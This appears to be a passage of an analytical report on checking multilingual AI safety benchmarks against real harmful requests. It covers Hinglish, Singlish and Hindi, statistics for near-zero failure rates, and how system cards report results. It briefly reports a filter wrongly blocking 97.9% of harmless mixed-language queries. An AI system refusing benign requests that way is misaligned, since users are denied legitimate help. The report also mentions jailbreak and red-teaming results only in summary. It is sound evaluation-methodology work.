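3. Native speakers read random samples of conversations from consenting users, mark the harmful requests and assign each to a harm category. They do this without seeing how any of the models would reply.
4. Before any model answers the natural requests, the researchers publish their forecasts, the judge's instructions, the rules for excluding data and the largest error that would still count as success.
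5. Every model answers both kinds of prompt with the same settings and number of attempts. The same judge grades all the replies, with a separate correction for each language form.
6. The researchers compare failure rates within each harm category, then weight both sides by the categories' shares of natural requests.

The fifth step guards against the inconsistent grading that, as *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns, makes safety claims harder to compare.

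The forecast should predict the failure rate per harmful request, not the deployment harm rate, which also depends on exposure. A benchmark should not fail the test because Hinglish speakers make more harmful requests than expected.

If the forecasts fail, the developer could have Hinglish speakers retype the benchmark's requests in their own words to find out whether the wording or the requests themselves were the cause. If the failure rate then moves most of the way to the rate on natural prompts, the synthetic wording was the main problem. If it hardly moves, the benchmark probably contains the wrong requests.

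A benchmark with local content but artificial wording would also help, as the opposite case. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Experts in six Asia-Pacific countries thought up hazards based on local law, religion and custom. They wrote the prompts in English from templates such as "Should I...", paired each with an image, and translated them. One prompt is about packing an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore. Because these are everyday questions, they also test for harmful answers that the user did not seek, though only in models that accept images.

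Finding enough natural requests takes the most work. In the earlier illustrative figures, 2% of Hinglish conversations contained a harmful request, so native speakers would have to read 20,000 conversations to find 400 that did. If a model failed on 3% of those 400, the margin of error would still be about ±1.7 percentage points.

The researchers can use the other conversations to test a forecast of wrongful refusals. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure such refusals systematically. One is CSRT, the test by Yoo and colleagues that combines up to ten languages. In that study, a filter for statistically unusual text blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries.

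### Models, languages and levels

A benchmark can predict one thing well and another badly, so the study needs three separate tests.

| Test | Question | Measure | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models within a language | Do models with lower Hinglish scores fail less on natural Hinglish requests? | Rank correlation across models | The models' order on the English benchmark |
| Ranking languages within a model | Does this model fail most in the languages where it scores worst? | Rank correlation across languages | The previous model's order of languages |
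| Predicting the level | How often will this model fail on natural Hinglish requests? | Median error, as a factor | The English score, or the previous model's natural rate in Hinglish |

Pooling all models and languages in one correlation can hide a complete failure of the second test. Suppose a weak model scores 20%, 22%, 24% and 26% on the benchmark in four languages and fails on 10%, 9%, 8% and 7% of natural requests in those languages. A strong model scores 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% in the same languages and fails on 0.9%, 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.6%. Within each model, the benchmark ranks the languages in reverse order. The rank correlation across all eight pairs is about 0.5 because the benchmark correctly separates the weak model from the strong one.

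The way researchers find prompts can bias the ranking of models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI used attack prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refuse fewer of the prompts than Astra does, which OpenAI says is expected given how it made the test. A fair comparison would use prompts that were not selected to defeat any of the models being compared.

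The ranking of languages can reflect the quality of each language's data. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task on hate speech detection in which the best score was higher in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo posts were easier on average, and annotators agreed on them more often.

The level of the failure rate is the hardest to predict, because two benchmarks can give very different results for the same model in the same language. ChatGPT had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around local values, but 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. 53% and 1.6% could not both have been close to ChatGPT's failure rate on natural Chinese requests.

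The researchers should also hold out whole languages. For example, they should fit the correction without any Hinglish data and then use it to forecast the Hinglish results. Fitting it on some Hinglish prompts and testing it on others would not show how well it works for a language they have never measured. They should hold out related forms together, since romanised Hindi shares much of what makes Hinglish difficult.

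### An illustrative result

Suppose the study produced these invented results for one model.

| Language form | Benchmark failure rate | Natural failure rate | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 4% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Hinglish | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Singlish | 15% | 2% | 7.5 |

The benchmark ranks the four languages correctly except that it swaps Hinglish and Singlish, so the rank correlation is 0.8. This is weak evidence that the benchmark can predict the order, because four of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true one. A random order would therefore score this well one time in six. With eight languages, it would do so only about one time in 100.

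Even the one mistake in the order may be due to chance. Hinglish had 12 failures in 400 natural requests, and Singlish had 8 in 400. The study would need about 3,800 requests in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 2%.

The benchmark predicts the level of deployment harm poorly. Its median error is 3.3-fold, halfway between 2.7 and 4.0. The table compares the benchmark with two alternatives.

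| Forecast | Median error (factor) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark rate in each language form | 3.3 |
| The benchmark rate, divided by the median overestimate in the other three forms | 2.2 |
| The English benchmark rate of 1%, used for every form | 1.6 |

Of the three forecasts, the one with the lowest median error ignores every non-English prompt. It can't rank the languages, and its largest errors are dangerous underestimates. It predicts only a third of the Hinglish failures and half of the Singlish ones. The benchmark rates, by contrast, are all too high. A developer who compared only median errors would miss this difference, so the study should also report the direction of each error.

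The second row also shows why holding out languages matters. If the developer had divided all four rates by their own median overestimate of 3.3, the median error would have been 1.75 instead of 2.2. The lower figure would understate the error to expect in a fifth language.

### Why scores near zero cannot rank models

Suppose two models give no unsafe answers to the same 520 Hinglish prompts. By the rule of three, each probably fails on fewer than 0.6% of such prompts. One might fail on 0.5% and the other on 0.01%, a fiftyfold difference that the tied scores don't show.

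Small scores above zero are not much more informative than a score of zero. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. Both figures assume that the prompts are independent, rather than several versions of each request.

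Developers can still use a perfect score to rule out common failures, but not rare ones. If a model failed on 1% of prompts like those tested, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 would be 0.5%, so a perfect score is strong evidence against a rate that high. If it failed on 0.1%, the chance would be 59%. Kaur stresses that this conclusion applies only to prompts of the kind tested, and that it sets no limit on failures in deployment unless something links the test results to deployment.

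Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares five Claude models on child safety. When sent single harmful requests without a system prompt, the models gave harmless answers between 99.90% and 100% of the time. In longer conversations, their rates of appropriate behaviour fell to between 84% and 89%. The margins of error there were 3 to 6 percentage points, so even this harder test does not clearly rank the models.

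Harder prompts can separate models that tie at zero, but they make the absolute score a worse forecast of behavior in ordinary use. Making the prompts as hard as possible doesn't work, because an attack that defeats every model gives them all the same score. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones. Despite the high ASR, one attempt's result is only weak evidence of which kind of model was attacked.

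### What developers and institutes report now

Anthropic tested single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The system card gives one combined rate of harmless answers for all seven languages. The table shows this rate as a failure rate for two of the models.

| Model | Developer interface, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
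|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 does worse on the developer interface and better in the consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Ranking the models without that prompt would therefore mislead someone choosing the safer app. Anthropic also grades strictly. Many of the flagged Fable 5.1 answers discouraged drug use but included details about safer use, so 5.33% is a poor estimate of how often the model causes harm, even on these prompts.

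The combined rate can hide a higher failure rate in one language. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts and Fable 5.1 failed on 4% of them in six languages, an overall rate of 5.33% would mean it failed on about 13% in the seventh. The list also includes no dialects or mixed forms such as Hinglish.

OpenAI warns in its card that error rates on its difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The card describes those tests by category of harm and does not mention the prompts' languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results only as changes from an earlier model. A two-point improvement could mean that failures fell from 10% to 8% or from 3% to 1%, so readers can't use it to forecast a rate.

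Older reports included even less about languages. Yong and colleagues' 2025 survey covered 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. The survey recommends reporting the score for the worst language alongside the average. The open model Vicuna, for instance, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

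Government institutes have tested more openly across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and its automated judge did worst in Japanese and Telugu. Singapore led the exercise, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested safeguards in five categories, and protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially in languages other than English. The results are good evidence of this weakness, but they don't show how often speakers of those languages get unsafe answers.

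The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, summarised that exercise in a July 2026 brief on testing for weapons and cyber risks. The Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, harm category and attack method, along with how often raters disagreed. It also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, which would show whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter around it. Because a model may have been trained on the English original of a translated benchmark, the Forum wants developers to keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

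These are sensible rules for publishing a score, but they don't include checking the score against failures in use. That check would be very hard for the rare and catastrophic harms the brief covers. For common harms such as fraud, a developer could follow the rules and also make the check.

Many reports also leave out basic counts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. The model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, a figure closer to what users experience.

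### Wording for each level of evidence

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing what happened in a test, inferring what would happen with other prompts, and judging that one system is safer than another. Reports often go from describing test results to judging safety in a single sentence. The table gives wording that a developer could defend, with illustrative numbers.

| Evidence | Defensible wording |
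|---|---|
| One confirmed unsafe answer | "A weakness exists: the model can give unsafe help with fraud when asked in Hinglish." |
| A benchmark score | "The model answered 30 of 250 translated Hindi prompts unsafely, with one attempt at each. We have not tested whether this predicts failures in use." |
| No failures on 520 independent prompts | "The failure rate on prompts like these is probably below 0.6%. We can't rule out rarer failures." |
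| The same requests in two languages, with a judge checked in both | "On these requests, the safeguards fail more often in Hindi than in English." |
| Correct rankings in held-out languages | "Languages with higher scores on this benchmark usually have more failures per natural request, so we will examine Hinglish first." |
| Accurate levels in held-out languages | "We expect the model to answer between 1% and 4% of harmful Hinglish requests unsafely." |
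| Accurate levels and measured exposure | "We expect 1 to 4 unsafe answers to harmful Hinglish requests per 100,000 conversations." |

A large count of successful attacks supports only the first kind of claim unless the report also gives the number of attempts. The Forum's brief mentions a Singaporean red-teaming challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from models. That count establishes many weaknesses, but we can't calculate a rate from it without the number of attempts.

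The range in the last two rows should reflect the forecast's past errors as well as the number of prompts. Suppose the validation study's forecasts for held-out languages were usually within a factor of two. A forecast of 2% then becomes a range of 1% to 4%. If harmful Hinglish requests occur in 0.1% of conversations, 100,000 conversations contain 100 of them, which gives 1 to 4 unsafe answers. If exposure is also uncertain by a factor of two, the range widens to 0.5 to 8 unsafe answers. The developer should publish the wider range before release and the measured rate afterwards, even if the rate falls outside that range.
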